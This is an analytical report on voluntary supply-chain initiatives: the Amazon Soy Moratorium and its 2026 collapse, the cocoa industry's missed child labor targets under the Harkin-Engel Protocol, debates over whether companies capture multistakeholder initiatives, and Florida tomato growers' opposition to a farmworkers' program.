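Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which began in 2006, the traders who bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy refused to buy any grown on newly cleared land. The rule applied to farmers whether or not they had agreed to it, whereas palm oil companies could choose which plantations to certify and mostly left out the ones with forest. The best available study estimates that the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometers of forest in its first decade. But most of the traders left in early 2026, after the state of Mato Grosso withdrew tax breaks from companies that took part.

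### How a few buyers policed thousands of farms

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation in the Amazon. Two months later, Brazil's associations of vegetable oil producers (ABIOVE) and grain exporters announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared land. They renewed it repeatedly and, in 2016, extended it indefinitely. The ban first applied to land cleared after July 24, 2006. The cutoff later moved to July 22, 2008, to match Brazil's revised Forest Code, which allowed farmers to sell soy from forest land cleared between the two dates.

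A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies oversaw the ban, which makes it a multistakeholder initiative. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group enforced it. Each year the group ordered maps of soy fields in municipalities that grew a lot of soy, usually more than 5,000 hectares, and compared new fields with the government's satellite maps of deforestation. It then used field visits and a public registry of farm boundaries to identify the farms that broke the rule, and put them on a list that traders had to check before buying. According to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch), the monitored area contained 98 percent of the Amazon's soy in 2018–19, although the group checked only clearings larger than 25 hectares.

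Unlike most factories that undergo social audits, the farmers did not choose or pay the people who checked on them. They also had few other buyers. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, point out that a small number of companies bought the soy and financed much of the farming, so a farmer on the list could lose a customer and a lender at once. The working group found only 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule, or 1.4 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon.

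### How much forest did it save?

In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. Gibbs and colleagues found that by 2014 this had fallen to about 1 percent, even though the area of soy had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, the neighboring region of savanna and woodland where the moratorium didn't apply, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

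These numbers show that farmers stopped planting soy directly on cleared forest, but not that the forest survived, since ranchers could have cleared it for cattle instead. Deforestation in the Amazon had also been falling since 2004, when the government began a large campaign against it.

Heilmayr and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened without the moratorium. They recorded deforestation from 2002 to 2016 at 279,360 forested points on a two-kilometer grid. The moratorium's border follows the natural edge of the rainforest, but many government policies cover the "Legal Amazon", an administrative region that also includes part of the Cerrado. Within that region, forest on both sides of the moratorium's border was subject to many of the same policies, but only the rainforest side was subject to the moratorium.

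After 2006, on land suitable for soy, yearly deforestation fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. Some of that gap could have come from something that affected the whole rainforest, such as extra policing. On land unsuitable for soy, where the moratorium should have had little effect, the gap was only 0.13 points. Subtracting it gives

0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57 points.

This is called a triple-differences design because it compares periods, regions and types of land. Estimating all three comparisons together, with further controls, gives an effect of 0.66 percentage points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98. Over the decade, deforestation on soy-suitable land was 35 percent lower than it would have been without the agreement, give or take 16 percentage points. This saved 18,000 square kilometers of forest, give or take 9,000.

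Palm oil certification in Indonesia, which covered mostly cleared land, achieved a similar percentage cut but saved only 21 square kilometers.

### Government enforcement, registration and prices

The moratorium explains only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Amazon. Earlier research that Heilmayr and colleagues cite found that public policies reduced Amazon deforestation by 54 percent.

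Falling soy prices probably don't explain the drop in deforestation attributed to the moratorium, since they would have affected farmers on both sides of the border. Government enforcement is harder to rule out. Deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Cerrado also fell relative to other land there, perhaps because the government's new penalties worried large soy farmers more than ranchers. If officials pursued soy farmers harder inside the rainforest than just outside it, the moratorium's estimated effect would include some of the effect of enforcement. The estimate held up when Heilmayr and colleagues accounted for satellite policing, limits on farm credit and the government's blacklist of high-deforestation municipalities. But they had only about four years of data from before the moratorium to check that deforestation had been following similar trends in the two regions.

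Their results for different parts of the Amazon are some of the best evidence that the moratorium itself mattered.

| Soy-suitable forest | Change in yearly deforestation |
|---|---|
| On the farm registry, moratorium not in force | −0.05 points, not significant |
| Under the moratorium, neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 points, not significant |
| Under the moratorium and registered | −1.15 points |
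| Under the moratorium and monitored | −1.14 points |
| Under the moratorium, monitored and registered | −1.53 points |

Neither registration nor the threat of losing buyers had a detectable effect alone, and without registration nobody could identify violators. Registered and unregistered farms may have differed in other ways, because farmers who wanted to sell to the traders had a reason to register. Still, a general government crackdown would not obviously produce this pattern.

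Growers' groups rely on a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation, which found that the moratorium's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (Barros, 2026) reports that the study attributes the fall in deforestation to government policy. The researchers left out the municipalities on the government's blacklist because, they argued, the moratorium's effect there couldn't be separated from the government's. That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion removes the places where deforestation was highest and the moratorium could have prevented the most.

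In the same study, soy directly accounts for only 2.4 percent of clearing in the Amazon. If that figure comes from years when the moratorium was in force, it could be low because the ban worked. The moratorium could also discourage clearing for cattle. Ranchers and speculators often clear forest hoping to sell the land to soy farmers later, and the ban made newly cleared pasture worth less to those farmers. The 18,000 square kilometer figure is plausible only if this indirect effect was large.

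### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Gibbs and colleagues found that at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking its rules. Most of the gap arose because the moratorium covered only the field where soy grew. A farmer could clear forest for pasture on one part of the farm and keep selling soy grown on another.

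Clearing forest on soy farms for other uses counts as leakage only if the moratorium increased it. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in this clearing in the Amazon, compared with soy farms in the Cerrado. Clearing also did not rise in the parts of the Amazon that the working group didn't monitor. Many soy farmers kept clearing forest for cattle, but apparently no more than they would have without the moratorium.

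It is less clear whether soy farmers moved to the Cerrado. Heilmayr and colleagues found no relative increase in deforestation on soy-suitable land near the border, but their method can't rule out a shift to more distant areas. In the eastern Cerrado, the newest soy frontier, nearly 40 percent of soy expansion between 2007 and 2013 replaced native vegetation. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) accept that the moratorium may have pushed some deforestation there.

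### The growers' objections

The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80 percent of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium barred soy from any land cleared after 2008, including land the owner could legally clear. Farmers also had little say in writing the rule. Rodrigo Bressane, a lawyer for Mato Grosso's farm federation, said in AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026) that companies are free to set their own buying policies. He objects to companies with most of the market adopting the same policy together, because farmers then have to meet it to sell at all.

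Growers also say the moratorium lowered their prices. Their evidence is a survey of 1,091 Mato Grosso farmers, who volunteered to take part and mostly reported their own prices. Rausch and colleagues compared areas under the moratorium with nearby areas outside it and found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received. They also estimate that farmers had legally cleared only about 7,400 square kilometers of soy-suitable land after the cutoff, mostly on properties that don't grow soy now. Soy farms already had more than twice that area of eligible cleared land to expand onto.

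Researchers on both sides have ties to the dispute. The growers' study came from researchers who had attended meetings at the competition authority along with growers' representatives. The 2026 analysis came from a team that includes staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which took part in the court case, and WWF's Swiss branch helped fund the analysis. In any case, a farmer who cleared land legally and can't sell the crop still has a complaint, even if average costs are low.

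### How the agreement lost its members

Farm groups attacked the moratorium in two ways, one of which was through state taxes. Mato Grosso's *Lei nº 12.709* of October 2024 denies tax breaks and public land to companies that join agreements restricting farming on land that environmental law doesn't protect. Rondônia passed a similar law. Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law in December 2024 but later allowed its main penalty to take effect on January 1, 2026.

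The other was a complaint to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, by the agriculture committee of Congress. CADE's investigators accused 30 exporters of forming a cartel and described the agreement as "private self-regulation without legal provision", according to All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned trade impact seen as limited*. They ordered the companies to stop collecting and sharing the information the agreement depended on. CADE (2025) upheld this order in September but delayed it until January 1, 2026. In November Dino suspended CADE's case until the Supreme Court could rule.

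The competition case was therefore on hold when the traders left. ABIOVE, whose members include Cargill, Bunge and ADM, announced its withdrawal in January 2026, and the traders Amaggi and Glencore left too. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) attributes the decision to the Mato Grosso tax law. Companies could have stayed and given up the tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website listed no signatories. The soy traders could leave as soon as staying became expensive, whereas brands under the Bangladesh Accord had signed a fixed-term contract.

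On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it. Six justices supported this, while three thought CADE should decide. But the court upheld the state tax penalties. Dino reasoned that companies may buy from whomever they like, and states may likewise choose whom to give tax breaks (Macia 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja*). Edson Fachin, the court's president, disagreed about the tax breaks, arguing that governments shouldn't use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

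CADE closed its investigation later that month. The ruling is unlikely to revive the agreement because the tax penalty that drove the traders out remains. ABIOVE welcomed the decision but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). Growers have promised to fight any replacement.

Rausch and colleagues predict that ending the moratorium will cause about 14,000 square kilometers of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 6,700. They calculated this from the 2020 estimate, so it is not independent evidence of the moratorium's value. Actual deforestation in the next few years will be a better test, though government policy and soy prices will again complicate the comparison.

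### Why joint action worked and invited a cartel case

A farmer who clears forest can still sell soy if only one trader refuses it, but clearing forest for soy stops being profitable when the buyers of 90 percent of the crop refuse together. Competition authorities have good reason to distrust this kind of power, since buyers who can jointly shut out a farmer for clearing forest could also do so to force down prices. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, who co-wrote the 2026 analysis, replies that the traders united to limit deforestation, not to shut out competitors. The lack of a detectable price difference supports him. But whatever the traders' motive, the moratorium worked by excluding some farmers.

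Separate company policies would carry less legal risk but probably protect less forest. Most of the traders that left still have their own public deforestation commitments. Rausch and colleagues expect the market to split, with soy from older fields going to strict buyers and soy from newly cleared land going to other buyers. The Cerrado never had a joint ban. *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation* (Ojeda, 2026) reports that the four companies did business there with a farmer after Brazil's environmental agency had found 1,800 hectares of unauthorized clearing on one of his farms, in the state of Piauí.

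A public list could replace part of what the traders did together. A 2023 decree already lets Brazil's environment ministry publish the names of farms with no deforestation since 2008. Each trader could then choose to buy only from those farms without exchanging information with competitors. A trader that did so might still lose its tax breaks in Mato Grosso, where the law covers "any other forms" of commitment as well as agreements. However, the law exempts sales that must meet the buying country's rules. Traders could therefore screen out newly cleared land for European customers once the European Union enforces its deforestation law. That law's cutoff is 2020, twelve years later than the moratorium's.

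## Why did the cocoa industry miss its child labor targets?

In 2001, chocolate companies' trade associations promised to certify that cocoa was free of the worst forms of child labor. Unlike the soy traders, the companies had no list of farms to check before they bought. The industry missed deadlines in 2005, 2008 and 2010. A later goal, to cut these forms of child labor in Ivory Coast and Ghana by 70 percent by 2020, failed by a wide margin. Over roughly the decade before 2020, the share of farm children in the two countries' cocoa areas who did hazardous work on cocoa rose from 30 to 43 percent, largely because many more families had started growing the crop.

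### How a voluntary agreement replaced a labeling law

In June 2001 the Knight Ridder newspapers published reports of child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, which exported more than 40 percent of the world's cocoa. As Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa later told the Senate in *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor* (Harkin 2002), Representative Eliot Engel of New York then persuaded the House to pass an amendment giving the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to create a label certifying that no child slaves had helped produce the chocolate. The label was to appear on all chocolate sold in the United States within a year. The agency and the companies protested that this was impossible. Harkin called the companies to a meeting and warned that the Senate might also pass an amendment unless they agreed to a plan with deadlines.

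The plan became the Harkin-Engel Protocol of September 2001. Its only parties were two industry bodies, the Chocolate Manufacturers Association and the World Cocoa Foundation, which signed on behalf of all their members. Executives of eight companies, including Hershey, Mars, Nestlé's US chocolate business and Barry Callebaut, added their personal support. The witnesses included three members of Congress, the Ivorian ambassador, an international union federation, three nonprofits and an official of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The three nonprofits also signed a joint statement with the industry later that year, according to Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions.

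The label would have covered only slavery, while the Protocol covered everything that an ILO convention calls the worst forms of child labor, including trafficking and work likely to harm a child's health or safety. By July 1, 2005, the industry was to "develop and implement" public standards for certifying that cocoa was produced without any of these. But the standards would be voluntary, and the Protocol set no penalty for missing the date. The Senate never took up a labeling amendment of its own.

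### Four deadlines

| Deadline | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Standards to certify cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labor | A new foundation and small pilot projects, but no certification |
| July 2008 | A certification system covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Ivory Coast and Ghana | Surveys of areas producing half the cocoa, with independent checks unfinished |
| End of 2010 | An independently verified system covering all cocoa areas in both countries | Not in place |
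| 2020 | 70 percent less of the worst forms of child labor in the two countries' cocoa sectors | Hazardous work more common than at the start |

When the first deadline arrived, the two lawmakers said they were disappointed and announced a new deadline together with the industry. *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* (Harkin and Engel, 2005) reported that the industry would spend more than $5 million a year on certification and on programs for West Africa's cocoa farmers. This came to around $3 a year for each of the more than 1.5 million cocoa-farming families.

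In 2001, "certification" meant a guarantee about the cocoa itself. By the second deadline, it meant a process in which governments would survey farm households, publish how common child labor was, and direct help to where it was needed. *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* (Harkin and Engel, 2008), the second statement made with the industry, described this process and acknowledged that it was "not the same as product certification". The new definition let the industry report progress on certification without certifying any cocoa. The surveys were useful, but a government could complete one on time and still find that half the children were doing dangerous work.

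After the industry missed its first deadline, the lawmakers commissioned Tulane University to monitor its progress (International Labor Rights Forum, *Harkin, Engel say child labor protocol must continue*, 2008). Tulane's *Oversight of Public and Private Initiatives* (2011) assessed the industry against each article of the Protocol. The industry had acknowledged the problem, supported research and set up the International Cocoa Initiative, a foundation that runs projects in cocoa villages. But the industry had not spent enough money, set up independent monitoring of compliance, or created the promised certification standards. Projects to help children had not reached about 69 percent of cocoa communities in Ghana and 96 percent in Ivory Coast. Fewer than 5 percent of children in cocoa areas had ever knowingly taken part in one.

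The industry, the lawmakers, the US Department of Labor and the two West African governments announced the 70 percent goal in September 2010, in the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*. It was a better kind of goal because it concerned children's lives and a survey could show whether it had been met. But the framework called for "joint efforts by key stakeholders", so no single company or government was responsible for the result. The industry initially pledged $7 million over five years, or about a dollar a year for each child whom researchers later estimated to be doing hazardous work on cocoa. Companies also paid for their own programs.

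### What the surveys found

The US Department of Labor paid Tulane to survey farm households in cocoa-growing areas in 2007, 2008–09 and 2013–14. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, did the next survey in 2018–19. It estimated that 1.56 million children aged 5 to 17 were in child labor in cocoa production, split almost evenly between the two countries, and that 1.48 million of them did hazardous work.

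Work by children counts as child labor if it is hazardous or exceeds the legal hours for the child's age. In Ivory Coast, for example, the limit for children under 12 is one hour a week. NORC classed a child's work as hazardous if in the past year it had involved sharp tools, heavy loads, land clearing, farm chemicals, long hours or night work. A child who carried a few heavy sacks at harvest therefore counted the same as one who regularly helped with pesticides.

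The slavery that prompted the Protocol is much less common. NORC found that 94 percent of children who worked on cocoa farms did so for parents or other relatives. In Tulane's earlier survey, fewer than 0.5 percent reported that someone outside the family had forced them to work. But household surveys can easily miss trafficked children. Tulane also found people through personal contacts in Burkina Faso and Mali who had worked in cocoa as children, and interviewed them. Of the 413 who had been trafficked, only 2 had ever had contact with an organization that could help them.

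The figures below come from the International Cocoa Initiative's *ICI technical summary of NORC Report*. The percentages of children are based on all farm households in cocoa areas, including those that didn't grow cocoa.

| | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in child labor on cocoa | 31% | 45% |
| – Ivory Coast | 23% | 38% |
| – Ghana | 44% | 55% |
| Children in hazardous work on cocoa | 30% | 43% |
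| Farm households that grew cocoa | 55% | 86% |
| Cocoa output of the two countries | 1.9 million tonnes | 3.1 million tonnes |

A 70 percent cut in the rate of hazardous work would have brought it down to 9 percent.

### Why the rate rose when cocoa families changed little

Suppose a district has 1,000 children in farm families, and half the children in cocoa-growing families work on cocoa. If 550 children are in cocoa families, 275 work on cocoa, or 27.5 percent of all the children. If other families switch to cocoa, raising the number of children in cocoa families to 860, then 430 work on cocoa, or 43 percent. The rate rises by more than half, although the average cocoa family behaves as before. Even if the share of children working within cocoa families fell from 50 to 40 percent, the number working would still rise from 275 to 344.

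Something like this happened in West Africa. If nearly all child labor on cocoa takes place in families that grow it, dividing the overall rate by the share of households growing cocoa gives a rough rate for those families:

2008–09: 31 ÷ 55 ≈ 56 percent

2018–19: 45 ÷ 86 ≈ 52 percent.

NORC's direct figure for cocoa-growing households in 2018–19 was 50 percent, so the method is roughly accurate. Its estimates suggest that children in cocoa families were about as likely to be in child labor as ten years earlier, or slightly less likely. Rates by area support this. The rate rose from 6 to 33 percent in the areas that produced the least cocoa, while the change from 43 to 47 percent in the areas that already produced the most was not statistically significant.

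So the rise doesn't show that the industry's programs backfired. Many of the additional children may already have been working on other crops, since 60 percent of the children in NORC's survey were in child labor in some kind of farming. But the 2010 goal was a large reduction, and a flat rate within cocoa families falls far short of that. Growth in cocoa farming is also part of the problem to solve, because the framework said the surveys would measure the number of children affected, and companies bought the extra cocoa.

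ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) makes an invalid comparison between Tulane's estimate of 2.1 million children in child labor in 2013–14 and NORC's later estimate of 1.56 million, an apparent fall of a quarter. An independent expert group found that the earlier surveys had weighted their samples incorrectly and overestimated how many children lived in cocoa areas.

The 2008–09 survey lacks the information needed to separate cocoa-growing households from other farms, and the 2013–14 survey's sample was not representative of farm households in general. Researchers can therefore compare child labor rates over ten years for all farm households, but only over five for cocoa households. The International Cocoa Initiative, which the industry helps fund and run, complains that this limitation may hide recent progress. The five-year comparison of cocoa households shows no significant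 change in either country.

NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) presents this stability as a sign that efforts to reduce hazardous work may be succeeding. NORC also credited those efforts with the steady rate in high-production areas. The International Cocoa Initiative had good reason to welcome this finding, but it pointed out that the report gave no data to support it.

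Children who worked on cocoa reported an average of 8.3 hours a week, down from 10.6, but the share exposed to four or more kinds of hazard rose from 7 to 22 percent. Among all farm children in cocoa areas, exposure to farm chemicals rose from 5 to 24 percent, mostly because they carried water for spraying or were nearby when adults sprayed.

### Do company monitoring systems reduce hazardous work?

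The companies' main tool today is the child labor monitoring and remediation system. A trained local monitor, often from the farmers' cooperative, visits families, interviews parents and children, and records any dangerous work the children do. The company or cooperative then arranges help, which may be school supplies, a birth certificate the child needs to enroll in school, or a way for the family to earn more. The monitor returns to check whether the child has stopped doing the dangerous work.

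This has an advantage over a social audit, because a family that admits to child labor gets help. But cooperatives and families still have reasons to hide it. A cooperative may worry that it will lose a buyer if the count is high, and parents may not want to tell a neighbor that they are breaking the law.

The systems have grown considerably since Tulane's surveys. Abidjan.net's *Lutte contre le travail des enfants* cites a 2025 annual report's figure of 1.68 million children supported in Ivory Coast, Ghana, Nigeria and Cameroon. That is more than NORC's estimate of the number of children in child labor in cocoa in Ivory Coast and Ghana, but the two figures measure different things, since a child can receive a schoolbag and still work with a machete. Individual projects are often small. The trader ofi and the nonprofit Solidaridad ran one from July 2025 to September 2026 that reached 3,460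 households in ten Ivorian cooperatives, according to allAfrica's *Lutte contre le travail des enfants* (2026).

The best evidence on whether such help works is thin. NORC compared households that had received particular kinds of help with similar ones that hadn't:

- Educational materials had no detectable effect, perhaps because the sample was too small.
- In Ivory Coast, help with earning a living went with a rate of child labor 10 percentage points lower, but no significant change in hazardous work.
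- In Ghana, safety training made 15- to 17-year-olds 14 points more likely to wear protective gear, again with no significant change in hazardous work.

Packages of several measures did better. Households in communities that received them were 28 percentage points less likely to have a child in hazardous work. That would be a very large effect, but the estimate comes from nine Ivorian communities with a package and nine without. Families in one village share a school, a road and often a buyer, so interviewing more of them adds little information, and a couple of unusual villages could have produced much of the gap. Kakaoforum's *NORC publishes new study on child labor in the cocoa growing areas* reports that a second NORC study, paid for by the World Cocoa Foundation, found less child labor where the industry had programs. But companies may have chosen villages with better-organized cooperatives,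 and those villages may have had less child labor to begin with.

Suppose the 28-point effect is real. A package that reached 5 percent of households would still reduce the overall share of households with a child in hazardous work by only

28 × 0.05 = 1.4 points.

Programs on the scale that Tulane found around 2009 could not have met the 2020 goal, however well they worked.

### Poor families and weak public services

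Companies often blame poverty, and it clearly matters. A family that can't afford to hire adults at harvest time will use its children. But higher income doesn't automatically remove the danger, as NORC's result for livelihood support suggests. A better cocoa price can even increase child labor by making children's work more valuable and drawing more families into cocoa.

The world cocoa price passed $12,000 a tonne in December 2024 and fell by more than half within a year. Farmers received only part of the increase, because authorities in Ghana and Ivory Coast fix the price that farmers are paid. In August 2026 the two countries, which together grow about 60 percent of the world's cocoa, pledged to cooperate on pricing so that farmers earn more (allAfrica's *Africa's Top Cocoa Producers Pledge Fairer Prices for Farmers* (2026)).

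Governments also failed to do their part. Tulane judged that both countries had strong laws against the worst forms of child labor but had long struggled to enforce them. A political crisis in Ivory Coast had also halted much of the work there by early 2011. The Ivorian state is still building its capacity. In July 2026, its national committee on child labor began training agents for "social traceability", according to Abidjan.net's *Le gouvernement ivoirien renforce la traçabilité sociale*.

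Lack of schooling is only part of the explanation. Attendance in Ivorian cocoa areas rose from 58 to 80 percent between the 2008–09 and 2018–19 surveys, but child labor on cocoa also rose. In Ghana, 96 percent of children went to school, yet child labor was more common than in Ivory Coast. Most children both attend school and work, and some work on cocoa to help pay for school.

### No cost for missing a date

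Poverty and weak government made the targets hard to reach, but both were obvious when the industry set them, and neither explains why the money and the projects stayed so small for so long. The most plausible reason is that the companies faced almost no consequences for delay. Each missed deadline led to a joint statement and a later deadline, and the only serious threat, a labeling law, had ended in 2001.

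The surveys didn't create much pressure either, even though they were more independent than the data behind most voluntary schemes. They measured child labor across whole countries, so they couldn't show whether Hershey's suppliers were doing better or worse than Nestlé's. A company that spent heavily would share the credit with competitors that had spent nothing. Tulane's researchers suspected that competition might make it impossible for the companies to regulate themselves, and suggested a disclosure law like the American one for minerals from Congo.

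The abandoned label might not have worked either. Companies would have had one year to comply and no way to inspect hundreds of thousands of small farms. They could have bought worthless certificates, as clothing brands sometimes did, or moved their orders to other countries and left Ivorian families poorer. A penalty for failing to trace cocoa or pay for monitoring would have been more realistic, because companies controlled whether they did these things.

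Lawsuits haven't forced companies to meet the targets. Six men from Mali, who said that traffickers had taken them to Ivorian cocoa farms as children, sued Nestlé's US subsidiary and Cargill. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the case couldn't continue because general business decisions made in the United States weren't a strong enough link to abuses abroad. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by eight Malians against several cocoa importers under US trafficking law, because they hadn't plausibly alleged that the importers knowingly took part in a venture with the people who had exploited them. Cocoa often passes through several middlemen who mix beans from many farms, which makes such a link very hard to prove. This also lets a company reduce its legal risk by not knowing where its beans come from.

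Import rules could make companies trace their cocoa. US law has long banned goods made with forced or indentured child labor, as Harkin reminded the companies in 2001, but most children on cocoa farms work for their own families. The European Union's deforestation law doesn't focus on labor, but it may affect more farms. From about the end of 2026, cocoa sold in the EU must have a traceable geographical origin. With three months to go, Ghana and Ivory Coast were preparing separately, according to Africa Intelligence's *Accra and Abidjan go separate ways on cocoa* (2026). If the EU enforces the rule, importers will have to know which plots their beans came from, which the industry could have required of itself since 2001. Satellite images can then show whether forest was cleared on those plots, but someone will still have to visit to find out who works there.

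## Do companies control the initiatives meant to hold them to account?

The cocoa industry was the only party to its 2001 agreement. Most international initiatives, by contrast, give civil society groups seats and votes, which should make it harder for companies to write themselves easy rules. Critics say companies often end up in control anyway, which they call capture. When MSI Integrity examined 40 initiatives in 2020, only five had affected people, such as workers or local residents, on their governing bodies. It concluded that the whole experiment with these initiatives had failed. That conclusion is broader than its evidence supports, but the evidence does show that many initiatives put most of the burden on suppliers and little on the large brands that buy from them.

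### How companies can gain control

Companies can gain influence over an initiative by funding it. MSI Integrity's *The Limitations of Ethical Certification and the Power of Employee Ownership* traces companies' power to their role in funding and running these schemes. If a scheme depends on membership or certification fees, it loses income whenever it expels a company. Many schemes also let companies choose and pay their own auditors, who can lose business if they are strict.

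Voting rules can protect companies even when they don't have a majority. On a board with six company seats and six for civil society groups, a stricter rule needs seven votes under majority voting, so it can't pass without the support of at least one company. If the board works by consensus, a single company can block it. Companies would likewise need support from civil society groups to weaken a rule, so the advantage goes to whoever shaped the original rules.

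Tyler Giannini, a co-founder of MSI Integrity, and Rebecca Tweedie, a former intern there, point out on its blog that many initiatives began after a scandal, and that the companies at fault helped both to design and to police them.

Much of the work happens in technical discussions, such as those about what counts as a serious breach. A large company can send a specialist to every meeting, while a small charity may have one person covering several schemes. Delay also favors the companies because it uses up the charities' money and time.

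Members can also leave, and MSI Integrity reports that in the worst cases, companies have done so rather than deal with abuses. Leaving is easier when a laxer scheme offers a similar label, so an initiative may soften its rules to keep members who haven't threatened to go.

These facts show how companies could take control, but not whether they have. A company that already meets a high standard may want strict rules, so that its competitors have to pay for the same improvements. The content of the rules is better evidence of whether companies are in control. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives that MSI Integrity analyzed, only two explicitly recognized that brands need to buy responsibly, although low prices and rushed orders help cause the abuses. Only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

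In its own 2015 evaluation, the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British scheme whose members include large retailers, identified companies' purchasing practices and weak unions as key obstacles to better working conditions. Fola Adeleke, a lawyer on MSI Integrity's board, wrote in 2020 that the initiative still hadn't dealt with purchasing. texfash's *Systemic and Structural Barriers Leading to Failed Sustainability Strategies in MSIs* describes research in which suppliers often saw initiatives as serving brands and retailers while suppliers bore more of the cost.

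Brands might argue that stricter rules on prices would have driven members away and left more workers with no protection. That may be true, and a weak rule can result from a reasonable compromise as well as from capture. But if these compromises regularly favor brands, workers are no better off than they would be under capture.

### What MSI Integrity's study can show

MSI Integrity chose the initiatives using much the same criteria as in its 2017 survey. Each had to have standards that applied in more than one country and affected human rights. Forty initiatives qualified, ranging from the Forest Stewardship Council to the UN Global Compact. Together they had over 10,000 member companies, including 13 of the world's 20 largest.

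The researchers drew on a decade of work, including interviews with hundreds of people and a review of more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules and policies. They also invited each initiative to check the data about it.

Nearly all the governing bodies included both companies and civil society groups, and 40 percent included governments. None had a majority of affected people. Amelia Evans, MSI Integrity's director, disputes the initiatives' frequent claim that civil society groups speak for workers and communities. She says most of these groups are large organizations with no direct ties to the communities, and few see representing them as their job. MSI Integrity interviewed almost 120 people in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon who worked for or lived near member companies. Most knew little or nothing about the initiatives that were supposed to protect them.

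The report concluded that initiatives are useful for learning, experimenting and building trust, but can't be relied on to protect people's rights. It urged governments to treat an initiative's existence as a sign of a gap in the law, and to fill that gap. It also called for new kinds of companies, with workers and communities at the center of ownership and decisions.

An initiative's documents can show who has a vote, but they are poor evidence of what companies do. Having workers on the board doesn't guarantee results, and an initiative without them could still get factories to unlock their fire exits. MSI Integrity acknowledged that documenting the effects of 40 initiatives was well beyond its capacity, and it relied largely on other researchers for evidence of those effects. It called their results for farming and forestry schemes mixed and inconclusive. This supports the conclusion that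 there is little evidence that initiatives protect people, which is a weaker claim than that they have failed.

MSI Integrity also judged initiatives mainly on what they publish, arguing that an initiative that publicly vouches for companies should give outsiders enough information to check its claims. This is a fair test of whether to trust an initiative, but an initiative that did good work in private would score badly.

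The choice of initiatives also matters. The 40 don't include two of the most effective schemes, the Amazon Soy Moratorium and the original Bangladesh Accord, each of which applied in a single country. Judy Gearhart, formerly of Social Accountability International, the organization behind the SA8000 factory certificate, found the report very helpful but thought it should have distinguished more between types of initiative. Policing suppliers for brands, for example, is very different from Fairtrade's work to help small farmers reach markets.

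### The case for keeping them

Bennett Freeman, a former US official, defended the initiatives in "Time to Bury MSIs?—Not so Fast", which Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published as part of a debate on the report. He had helped found or served on the boards of the four initiatives he discussed, so he knew them well but was not neutral.

Freeman argued that the founders meant the initiatives to set a minimum standard where governments couldn't or wouldn't act, not to replace governments, and that they wanted laws to follow where possible. His best example is the Global Network Initiative, which sets out how internet companies should respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Regulation by the governments making these demands wouldn't solve the problem, but the companies' home countries could still pass laws.

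Another of Freeman's examples, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, requires oil and mining companies to disclose what they pay governments, and governments to disclose what they receive. Citizens can then compare the two figures and ask where any missing money went. But he admits that some governments have harassed the activists who take part. He also criticizes the Fair Labor Association for having no unions on its board.

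Evans replied that outside pressure and more money might bring small improvements, but that three decades of trying was enough. In her view, initiatives need to limit companies' power but instead share power with them.

Freeman offers little evidence that the four initiatives changed companies' conduct. He is right that it is hard to prove an abuse would otherwise have happened, but that makes his own claims for the initiatives just as hard to check. Regulation is not a sure replacement, though. Adeleke describes reports of 22-hour shifts at Indian factories that supplied members of the Ethical Trading Initiative. Neither the initiative nor an existing Indian law setting standards for those factories had prevented the abuses.

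### Florida's tomato growers back a weaker scheme

In the mid-2000s the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization in Florida, was pressing fast-food chains to pay a penny more per pound for tomatoes and to buy from farms that followed a labor code. According to ProPublica, growers' trade groups fought back. The Florida Fruit and Vegetable Association created its own worker safety initiative, with fewer protections and no pay increase. The Florida Tomato Growers Exchange threatened a $100,000 fine for any farmer who worked with the coalition.

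According to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), the food industry also sponsored an auditing organization that visited farms near Immokalee and announced that it had found no slave labor. Later that day, workers who had worked on some of those farms escaped from a truck where a labor contractor had been locking them up at night. The council monitors the coalition's program, so it has an interest in telling this story, but contractors did plead guilty to forced labor.

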